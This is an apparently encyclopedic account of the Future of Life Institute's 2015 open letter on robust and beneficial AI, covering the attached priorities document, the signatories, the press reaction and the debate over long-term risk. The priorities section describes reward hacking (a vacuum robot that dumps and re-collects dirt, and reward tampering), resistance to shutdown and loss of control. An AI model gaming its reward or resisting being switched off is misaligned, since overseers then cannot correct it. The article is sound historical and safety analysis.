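# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter on AI research priorities: reception, criticism and influence

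## What the letter said, who wrote it and who signed

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, published in January 2015. In its four paragraphs, the signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". A twelve-page list of possible topics, the priorities document, accompanied the letter. Thousands of people signed, including many of the best-known AI researchers. The text is mild, and later interest has focused more on who signed it and whether their support gave credibility to the subject of long-term AI risk, meaning possible harm from future systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. AI researchers had mostly left that subject to outsiders.

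### The situation in 2014

FLI was less than a year old at the time. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) dates its official launch to 24 May 2014, with a public discussion that ranged from synthetic biology to AI. Its founders included Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) reported that volunteers ran the organisation. Its scientific advisory board included the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and the actor Morgan Freeman.

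Several of these people had spent 2014 warning the public about AI. In May, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) complained in a newspaper article, *Stephen Hawking*, that little serious research on the dangers was being done outside four non-profit institutes, including FLI. In July, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI far beyond human ability would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals. In October, Musk told an audience at MIT that AI might be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) brought the remark to a wide readership. Musk also leaned towards "some regulatory oversight", according to a fuller quotation in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential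 Risk (CSER), another of the four institutes. In December, Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

AI researchers had examined such fears as a profession once before, and were mostly sceptical. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers on "long-term AI futures". It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, the idea that computers could design computers more intelligent than themselves, which could then do the same. The panel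 was equally sceptical about large-scale loss of control. The group that dealt with these questions suggested outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were. But it saw value in more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, an idea the letter takes up.

Bart Selman of Cornell, the panel's other chair, discussed the shift in mood in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for FLI's January 2015 conference. He recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no urgency and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist, but he now saw a change "among a good fraction of AI researchers". The main cause was that machine perception had begun to work. For decades researchers had built methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply the sights and sounds. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had succeeded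 after many researchers had given up on neural networks, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale new to the field. Selman was giving an insider's impression, not survey results, and he added that researchers had no consensus on what to do.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a programme that combined uncontroversial topics with more speculative ones. Two of its four themes were economics and law. A third session covered how and when researchers might create human-level AI. The fourth, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk as speakers. The organising committee included Horvitz and Selman from the AAAI panel, all three founders of the AI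 company DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who with Norvig had written the field's standard textbook.

FLI admitted no press to the event, and nobody could share a participant's statements without that person's permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that FLI kept the event quiet until it was over. The caption to the group photograph names 79 people, including funders, economists, lawyers and FLI's helpers as well as AI researchers. Tallinn paid for much of the event.

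One participant wrote in a note for the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, that the letter circulated among the participants. It has no named author, but it lists Tegmark as the contact. Most of its sentences also appear almost word for word in the introduction to the priorities document, which Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute drafted, so the same people probably wrote most of both.

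### The four paragraphs

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is still online in full. It opens with a short history of the previous twenty years or so, when AI research had centred on intelligent agents, which are systems that perceive an environment and act in it. "Intelligence" here means roughly the ability to make good decisions. Shared theory, along with data and computing power, had brought successes in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and other tasks.

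In the second paragraph, the signatories argue that once a technique becomes commercially valuable, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment and leads to further improvement. They say there is a "broad consensus" that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effects on society will probably grow. They call an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable", and say it is therefore important to study how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", though they don't name any pitfalls.

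In the third paragraph, the signatories recommend expanded research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They present this as broadening the field, which until then had worked mostly on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". They cite the AAAI panel as a precedent and point to the priorities document for examples. The last paragraph, a single sentence, states that such research is important and timely and that there are concrete directions to pursue now.

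The signatories ask for nothing else. They name no sum of money, government or deadline, and they propose neither a pause in AI development nor any regulation of it, although Musk had spoken in favour of oversight less than three months earlier. The words "superintelligence", "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the letter, and "long-term" appears only in the name of the AAAI panel. By contrast, FLI's March 2023 letter called for a pause on training runs larger than GPT-4, as the institute's *Our history* recounts. The 2015 wording made signatures easier to collect, because people who thought superintelligence a fantasy and people who thought it the chief danger of the century could both sign without contradicting themselves.

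### The priorities document

The long-term worries are in the letter's attachment, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which covers short-term topics in one part and long-term topics in another. The surviving version is dated 23 January 2015, twelve days after the letter came out, so the first signatories may have seen a slightly different text.

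The short-term part begins with economic questions about which jobs automation will affect and in what order, what it will do to inequality, and which policies might help. Law and ethics come next, including questions about privacy and autonomous weapons. In the document's example, if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. The rest covers computer science under four headings, each corresponding to a way a system can fail its users.

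*Verification* means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Programmers can already do this for some conventional software; the document cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. AI systems are harder to verify because they operate in environments their designers only partly understand and because many learn. *Validity* concerns systems that meet their formal requirements but still behave badly ("Did I build the right system?"). *Security* is protection against deliberate manipulation by outsiders. *Control* means that people can still intervene meaningfully once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"), for instance by taking the wheel back from an automated car.

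The difference between verification and validity is easiest to see in the form of a verification theorem, which the document gives as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Even if the proof is flawless, the result can be harmful, because the assumptions φ may be false in the real world or the requirements ψ may be the wrong ones. A robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Norvig's textbook illustrates the second case. Its designers tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. If the floor has 100 grams of dirt on it, a robot that cleans once and stops scores 100. If it then tips the dirt out and collects it again, it scores 200, and it can repeat this without limit. The best policy by the stated measure is to dump and clean forever. The robot has not malfunctioned, and a verifier could prove that it does exactly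 what ψ requires.

The remedy in this case is to reward a clean floor instead of dirt collected. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and a proof cannot reveal it, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition against which to check ψ. Russell and colleagues openly acknowledge that verification cannot close this gap.

The long-term part applies the same four headings to systems that "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". Verification is harder for a system that rewrites itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from establishing, in the obvious way, that a similar successor is reliable. Validity becomes the problem of giving a powerful system the right values. Nobody can write down a whole body of law as a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), and a capable learner may find ways to tamper with its own reward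 signal. The document therefore suggests research on systems that infer what people want from what they do. Security now includes "containers" for systems that might themselves do harm. Control is difficult because a system pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish the task once it is off. The document calls systems without this tendency "corrigible" and recommends work on how to build them.

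"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justifies spending money on this work in 2015 by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their homes because a fire is possible, even if they think it unlikely, and the paper argues that a "non-negligible" probability of success in AI likewise justifies a modest research effort. Estimates of the chance that researchers will build such systems in the foreseeable future vary widely, but few people would say with great confidence that it is negligible, given the record of confident denials. Ernest Rutherford, for example, called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933.

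The analogy is persuasive about the size of the probability, but it skips a step. The probability in the insurance case is that of a fire, while in the AI case it is that AI research *succeeds*, which is a disaster only on further assumptions. Let *p* be the chance of success, *q* the chance that success would go badly without the research, *r* the share of that danger which early research could remove, and *L* the loss. The research is worth its cost *c* if *p* × *q* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. The insurance passage supports only the claim that *p* is not negligible. The case for *q* rests on the sections on values and control, and there is little support for *r* beyond the judgement that work on corrigibility "appears tractable and useful". If *L* is large enough, the other estimates can be quite vague, which is presumably why the argument is only for a "modest investment".

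Superintelligence appears at the very end, mostly in quotation. The document quotes the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion but uses an ellipsis to omit the rest of the sentence, in which Horvitz and Selman had reported the same scepticism about large-scale loss of control. The omission is significant because the section is about loss of control. The document then quotes Horvitz (2014), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the framing memo for a long-running Stanford project. In that passage, Horvitz asks whether people could one day lose control to superintelligences and what research might prevent it. Horvitz had co-chaired the sceptical panel, and five years later he put the question on a research agenda. That supports Selman's account of a changing mood, though asking whether loss of control could happen does not mean Horvitz expected it.

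### Who signed, and how many

The prominent signatories fall into four rough groups. Academics are the largest. Russell is first on the list, and Tom Dietterich, president of AAAI at the time, is close behind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two central figures in deep learning, also signed. The company signatories included DeepMind's three founders, Norvig and Ilya Sutskever of Google, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Horvitz, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The third group was researchers who already worked on long-term AI risk, among them Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student. The celebrities were Hawking, Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Musk is 37th on FLI's list and Hawking 46th. Four days after the letter's release, Musk announced $10 million for research grants, as the campaign group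 Stop Killer Robots noted.

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members of the 2008–09 panel, at least eight of whom are also among the letter's prominent signatories. The letter therefore had support from within the field, although outsiders had organised it.

The number of signatories rose quickly. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January, gave over 70, and The Register reported more than 150 a day later. The count was nearly 7,000 when AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the published form of the priorities document, put it at over 8,000. In 2026 the counter on FLI's page stood at 11,251. None of the later totals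 counts only AI researchers. The magazine's editor found journalists, artists, futurists, filmmakers and health-care workers among the signatories, so the evidence of opinion within the field is the early names rather than the later totals.

FLI's page now dates the letter 28 October 2015, which is wrong. CSER's notice, dated 11 January, reproduces the full text, and FLI's own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), has the same date. FLI's page on the Puerto Rico conference also has an October date, so the institute most likely reposted its older material that autumn.

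The January letter is easy to confuse with another FLI letter from the same year. In July 2015, Russell and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh, who had both signed the January letter, presented an open letter on autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). The July letter calls for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control", while the January priorities document only raised the question of whether anyone could define and enforce such a ban. The Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people among the July signatories, a breakdown it did not give for the January letter.

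## The criticisms: vague wording and sensational press coverage

The letter's mild wording helped FLI collect signatures but also left it open to criticism. Readers could not tell what danger the signatories had in mind, and some reporters filled in a danger themselves. Other critics accused people who worried about AI of being hostile to the technology or of worrying about the wrong harms. Many of these critics were responding to Musk, Hawking or Bostrom, and only some of their objections apply to the letter's text.

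### What "vague" could mean

Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans*, written about a day after the signing began, complained that experts who urged caution were "a bit less clear" about what to be cautious of. The writer had Hawking and Musk in mind more than the letter, but the remark also fits the letter, which mentions "potential pitfalls" without naming any. "Vague" could mean that the letter makes no falsifiable claims, that it covers too much without ranking anything, or that FLI worded it so that people who disagreed with each other could all sign.

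Some of the letter's claims can be checked. A survey could test whether there was a "broad consensus" on steady progress, and a historian could dispute that the field had worked mostly on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". The historian could cite Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who both later signed the letter and who argued in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents without credible means of making them safe. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quote that passage in the priorities document. But none of the letter's claims is about danger. The signatories give no probability, date or mechanism for harm, so no later event could show that they had worried too much or too little.

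The statement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" commits signatories to very little, because nobody would defend the opposite. It also doesn't specify who "we" are. If "we" means whoever owns the system, an autonomous weapon that kills the people its commander selects meets the requirement, although Russell, Dewey and Tegmark ask whether such weapons would become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists". A lender may want software to search an applicant's data for signs of risk when the applicant does not. If "we" means humanity, somebody has to decide what humanity wants when people disagree, and the signatories don't suggest how. The statement is most useful for outcomes nobody wants, such as a vacuum cleaner that dumps and re-collects its own dirt.

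People mainly disputed the letter's claim about timing. The signatories call the research "timely" and say that people can pursue some of it "today". In *The AI Wars*, Conn (2015) reported for FLI on a symposium that December at a leading machine-learning conference, where the speakers disagreed much more about when to start work on AI safety than about whether to do it. Andrew Ng of Baidu compared worries about human-level AI to worries about travel to Alpha Centauri. He was glad that other people studied the ethics of AI, but did not want to spend time on it himself. LeCun, who had signed the letter, also thought such AI too distant to be worth considering. He could consistently hold both positions because "research" in the letter includes work on driverless cars and the job market, which makes the claim about timing easier to accept for the people most likely to reject it.

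A defender of the letter can reply that it is only a cover note and that the attached priorities document supplies the detail. The document does have plenty of content, but Russell, Dewey and Tegmark say that their examples "should by no means be construed as an exhaustive list", and they rank none of them. The topics range from wage forecasts to reasoning under logical uncertainty, and a funder with money for five projects would learn mainly that all of them might be useful. The division into short-term and long-term concerns is based on when a problem might arise, not how important it is. The lack of a ranking is a little odd in a paper with "priorities" in its title, though they presumably meant priorities for the field as a whole, compared with its usual work on making AI more capable. They may also have had little basis for a ranking in 2015. For example, they note that researchers had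 done little work on how learned concepts would carry over to radically new situations.

Critics charged that FLI worded the letter so that opponents could all sign it, and they were right. Bloomberg reported on 4 February 2015 that Tegmark had circulated it to find common ground between people who thought superintelligence a serious threat to human existence and people like Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and felt that one-sided press attention to the risks "impugned" the field. In a short essay, *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), Tegmark wrote that the most interesting question about AI "isn't what we think about it, but what we do about it". On that view, agreement on what to do is worth having even among people who disagree about why.

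Whether the letter's vague wording is a fault depends on how people use the signatures. They are good evidence that respected researchers thought work on making AI beneficial was worth doing, but they are not evidence that any particular signatory expected people to lose control of AI. Anyone who cites the letter as a mass warning of an AI takeover misrepresents what the signatories endorsed.

### FLI's later letters

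FLI soon tried a blunter style. WGBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) contrasted the "forceful tones" of the July weapons letter with the January one. In March 2023, FLI called for a pause on training of at least six months. In 2025, it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. An outsider could tell whether a laboratory had obeyed either of these demands, whereas the January 2015 letter made no demands to obey.

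These demands did not reduce the number of signatures. The 2023 letter collected more than 30,000 and the 2025 statement has 134,015, both far more than the January 2015 letter. But the signatories changed, at least in 2023. FLI's page names 86 prominent signatories of the 2015 letter, and at least 11 of them signed the 2023 call for a pause: Russell, Bengio, Selman, Musk, Wozniak, Tallinn, Moshe Vardi, Alan Mackworth, Grady Booch, Steve Omohundro and Huw Price. DeepMind's three founders, LeCun, Norvig, Sutskever, Horvitz and the head of Nvidia are missing from the usual list of the 2023 letter's notable signatories. So is Yudkowsky, who thought the letter did not go far enough.

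The disruption a pause would have caused probably explains more of the names missing from the 2023 letter than the precision of its wording does. The July 2015 weapons letter was also precise, and thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. A weapons ban would not have disrupted most of those researchers' work, while a pause would have stopped important work at companies whose leaders had been happy to sign in January 2015. AI had also changed a great deal in the eight years since then. The 2023 letter's precision did not end complaints about vagueness, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

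### The press coverage

The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong because the signatories made no pledge and wanted more research. The article gave a reasonable summary of the letter, then added Hawking's warning from December that AI could end the human race. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which it put decades away, and described the letter as a pledge to keep AI within human control. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), from the news agency AFP, was calmer but attributed to the letter concerns about weapons, driverless cars and loss of control that are only in the attachment.

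Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) came out the same week and attacked the BBC and CNET. Its writer called the BBC headline a falsehood and complained that neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter, which he described as "a pretty bloodless affair". Both had relied on documents already online, and reporters in general kept reusing quotations from Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers. Viktoriya Krakovna, an FLI founder, told the magazine she was alarmed that reporters concentrated almost entirely on superintelligence. FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people", and Selman likewise said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria.

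The article is right about the letter's text but less reliable about the people who organised it. The writer said FLI hoped researchers would explore runaway AI, though not "with any particular urgency". Then Musk announced the donation to FLI and talked about scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. In an update, the writer admitted having "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence". The BBC had described FLI more accurately, as an institute that tries to head off risks that could wipe out humanity.

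The criticism of the journalists is therefore fair where it concerns what the signatories wrote. A separate criticism is that FLI invited such coverage by using famous people from outside the field. In FLI's defence, Russell, Dietterich and Horvitz were at the top of the list, and Musk and Hawking were well down it. But both Musk and Hawking sat on FLI's advisory board, and both had made alarming statements about AI in the previous three months, so it was easy to predict that reporters would pick them out. Even the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), a notice about two of the university's own professors, mentions Hawking and Musk as the other notable signatories.

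FLI benefited from the attention, but its response to the coverage was also mixed. Krakovna objected to it, while Galef's announcement on FLI's website listed the BBC and CNET stories as sample coverage, next to the Popular Science article that attacked them. In December, Conn deplored "media fear mongering" and, a paragraph later, cited the "countless articles" quoting Musk, Hawking and others among the events of a big year for AI safety.

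In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) calls people like Musk and Hawking "expanding experts" because their standing in one field gives them a hearing in another. Galanos traces their warnings about AI through the press and into British, American and EU policy documents between 2014 and 2018, and finds that AI experts were largely absent from these debates. The letter does not fit this account easily, because AI experts dominated the top of the list of signatories. The press coverage fits it better, since Musk and Hawking often overshadowed the experts who signed.

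Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied thirty years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, up to 2016. They had three paid workers rate each of more than 8,000 paragraphs on AI and robots for optimism and for particular hopes and fears. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, so "panic" is a poor description of that newspaper's coverage, at least. But the share of AI articles that raised concerns about loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s.

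That last result is based on thin data. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and they counted a paragraph if even one of three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. A similar rise in Reddit posts gives the trend some support. But yearly figures cannot separate any effect of the letter from the effects of Bostrom's book, the warnings of 2014 or the progress of AI itself, and Horvitz had signed the letter.

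Some later complaints about celebrities were not about the letter. In 2017 Musk told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported that Subbarao Kambhampati, then head of AAAI, said "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting the public debate. Toby Walsh called the remarks alarmist in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Walsh and Musk had both signed the January 2015 letter, which again shows how little its signatories had to agree on.

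### The "anti-AI" charge

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives an annual "Luddite Award" for what it considers the year's worst opposition to innovation. For 2015, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse and, separately, campaigners for a ban on killer robots. The alarmists won with 27% of a public vote. ITIF (2016) argued that talk of doom frightens the public and policymakers, which erodes support for AI research and slows progress that the economy needs. Its president, Robert Atkinson, named Musk and Hawking and complained about Musk's 2014 "summoning the demon" remark, but acknowledged that Musk was funding research, including work on safety. The award announcement does not mention the letter.

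In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) had already answered ITIF's longer report on the nominees, which by their account also dismissed long-term safety research as unnecessary. That dismissal does conflict with the letter. They replied that the hardest questions may take decades to answer, so it is prudent to start early even if human-level AI is far off. They wanted to keep AI research going, since an accident that damaged public confidence could slow it down. They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had raised similar worries, and argued that the word "Luddite" had lost its meaning if it applied to such people.

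Two of their other arguments are weaker. They wrote that "thousands of AI researchers" had endorsed the agenda in two open letters, but FLI published a count of AI researchers only for the weapons letter. They also noted that investment in AI had reached record levels during the debate. This makes it hard to believe that the warnings had done much damage, but investment might have been even higher without them. They were right on the main point, because a letter that calls for more AI research and raises the hope of ending disease and poverty is a strange target for an award against Luddites.

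In a critique of the award quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site, *Nature* defended Musk's and Hawking's "legitimate concerns" and said it was misleading to dismiss every concern about AI as fear of runaway machines. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the award dumb. Like ITIF's announcement, these replies were about the public argument over Musk and Hawking.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had met the accusation elsewhere too. In the conclusion of the published priorities document, they write that people had called their agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", and that they "vigorously contest this characterization". They don't say who had used the phrase. They argue that AI's growing power to affect society gives AI researchers a duty to make the effects good, and they believe this is possible.

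### The charge of distraction

ITIF feared that long-term worries would hold AI back, whereas Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the harm existing systems were doing in courts, hospitals and police departments. They cited a ProPublica investigation which found that software used by American judges wrongly flagged black defendants as future offenders almost twice as often as white defendants. They wanted researchers to draw on law, sociology and other disciplines to study how AI systems affect all parties at every stage, from conception to regulation.

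Crawford and Calo cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as their example of the distracting literature and do not mention the letter. Ryan Calo had signed it and, according to the University of Washington, gave substantial input to the priorities document. His positions are less inconsistent than they look, because the document covers short-term research first and at greater length, and even warns there that the gains from automation may be unequal "along lines of race, class, and gender".

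Still, a narrower version of the charge against the document has some merit. The document does not discuss biased decisions by software that courts, lenders or employers already use. Its example under machine ethics is a self-driving car that must weigh a small risk of injury against near-certain damage to property. Crawford and Calo call dilemmas of this type too narrow because they leave out larger questions, such as whether money spent on self-driving cars would be better spent on public transport.

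One of Crawford and Calo's own examples would count as a failure of validity under the priorities document. A program that predicted which patients would develop complications from pneumonia advised doctors to send people with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who had needed further care. The program did well by its formal measure, but its designers had relied on a false assumption about the data. The letter's signatories had already endorsed, at least in general terms, present-day work such as looking for these errors in a hospital.

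The same accusation was made again in 2023, about prominent public statements on the risk of extinction. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called them "self-serving hype" that drew attention away from "the concrete harms of AI today". Showing this would require evidence that attention or money had moved from present harms to distant ones, and neither Baker nor Crawford and Calo offer any. Fast and Horvitz found that in *New York Times* coverage, worries about ethics and jobs had grown in recent years along with worries about loss of control. Concern about loss of control had not displaced the other worries there, although newspaper coverage is weak evidence of how researchers spend their time.

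## Whether the letter made long-term AI risk a respectable research subject

In their complaint, Crawford and Calo assume that by 2016 long-term AI risk had enough standing to compete for researchers' attention. The letter may have helped give it that standing, but a subject can be respectable in three ways: researchers can raise it without ridicule, leading researchers believe the risk is serious, or researchers are willing to work on it themselves. One of these can be true without the others. Physicists, for example, can discuss time travel at a conference without expecting anyone to build a time machine or giving up their other projects.

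The argument that the letter made long-term AI risk respectable has four premises:

1. Leading AI researchers signed the letter.
2. By signing, they endorsed concern about long-term AI risk.
3. The subject's standing was low before January 2015 and higher afterwards.
4. The letter caused the rise.

Leading AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Eric Horvitz, signed the letter. If "respectable" means that leading researchers believe the risk is serious, it is essential to know whether they signed because they believed this. Their reasons matter less if the word means freedom from ridicule, because a graduate student who wanted to talk about superintelligence in 2015 could point to their names on an FLI letter either way.

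### What the signatories thought they were endorsing

Several signatories explained what they had in mind, which was often something other than superintelligence. Selman, who contributed to both the letter and the priorities document, told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought runaway AI was a job for "a few people", who would first have to define the problem, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. His doubts were technical, since the difficulty of a computing problem can grow exponentially with its size. A method that would work with unlimited resources may therefore be useless in practice, and extra computing power may not bring a matching increase in ability. He would not rule superintelligence out, but he supported only a very small research programme on it.

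Dietterich and Horvitz, second and third on FLI's list, published a joint article at about the same time. They wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged more in science fiction, but described three real risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, and "Sorcerer's Apprentice" failures, in which a system follows an instruction literally rather than as its user meant it. They asked governments and philanthropists to fund research on all three. People who worried about superintelligence disagreed online about the article. One thought it played down the danger, while another thought it was meant to reassure the public that researchers had safety in hand and deserved more money for it. The second reading also fits Selman's description of FLI's letter.

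Etzioni, another signatory, later argued publicly that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. His evidence was a one-question survey, described in detail in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 AAAI sent the survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who have long and significant records in the field. The question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?", with superintelligence defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 fellows who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". In an article that September, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

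Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked about one in a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Bostrom's argument also did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and he expected it later than the researchers he surveyed did. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question, so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell added that by the same logic people should ignore the worst risks of climate change because they are decades away.

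Etzioni had also complained that pessimists overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this argument to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity might become cheap. In his response of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that his article offered unique data, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

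Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, since someone who expects superintelligence in fifty years may welcome it or dread it. But their figures are weaker than they made them sound. The 15% covers outcomes that are merely "on balance bad" as well as catastrophes. They also suggested that Etzioni could have used the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, but the fellows apparently could not answer "don't know". Neither side mentioned the letter, which Etzioni and Russell had both signed, and it would not have helped either argument.

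In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander collected researchers' public statements on AI risk. His Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists ten prominent living researchers who had spoken about extreme risk or the near prospect of superintelligence, including Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Alexander also looked at the best-known sceptics and found their views surprisingly close to those of their supposed opponents. LeCun called an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off, but said "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. Alexander wrote that both camps wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on the preliminary problems and nobody to panic or ban research. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, concluded for FLI that there was less controversy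 than one might expect.

Alexander chose people for having made strong statements, so his list shows that some respected researchers held such views but not how many did. The agreement was also shallow, since Alexander thought the real dispute was over whether researchers could safely wait until the problem was closer, and he saw little sign that most of them had considered how quickly an AI system might improve itself. The second premise therefore holds only in the weak sense that the signatories endorsed some research on a list of topics that included long-term risk.

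### The subject's standing before and after

Alexander, who had been on the receiving end, recalled that in 2007 the usual response to the subject was to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed it. The staff of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making venture that grew partly out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, were more cautious but had a similar impression. They had begun by trying to work out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments, and paused the inquiry when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, which they attended. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), which sets out the project's early thinking, says that before the letter the subject had received "limited attention" from mainstream computer scientists, apart from some discussions the staff found unconvincing.

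They were unsure what the signatures meant. They reasoned that if the signatories were endorsing research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If not, the signatories had signed without examining the question, which was also worrying because the people best placed to check for danger weren't checking. On this reasoning, the signatures support concern whatever the signatories believed. A sceptic could equally say that experts hadn't examined the question because they could see it wasn't worth their time.

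Resistance to long-term AI risk as a research subject continued after the letter. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, reported on four White House symposia on AI that summer, at which speaker after speaker insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Many of them then described research on control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought would matter for advanced systems too. Andrew Ng had by then also compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. In January 2017, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, wrote that fears of an existential threat did not match the main directions of AI research. They blamed "dire predictions" about one small area of it, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. As late as May 2023, the *Washington Post*, quoted in Slashdot's *Is Concern About Deadly AI Overblown?*,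 wrote that "formerly fringe beliefs" about machines destroying mankind were gaining traction.

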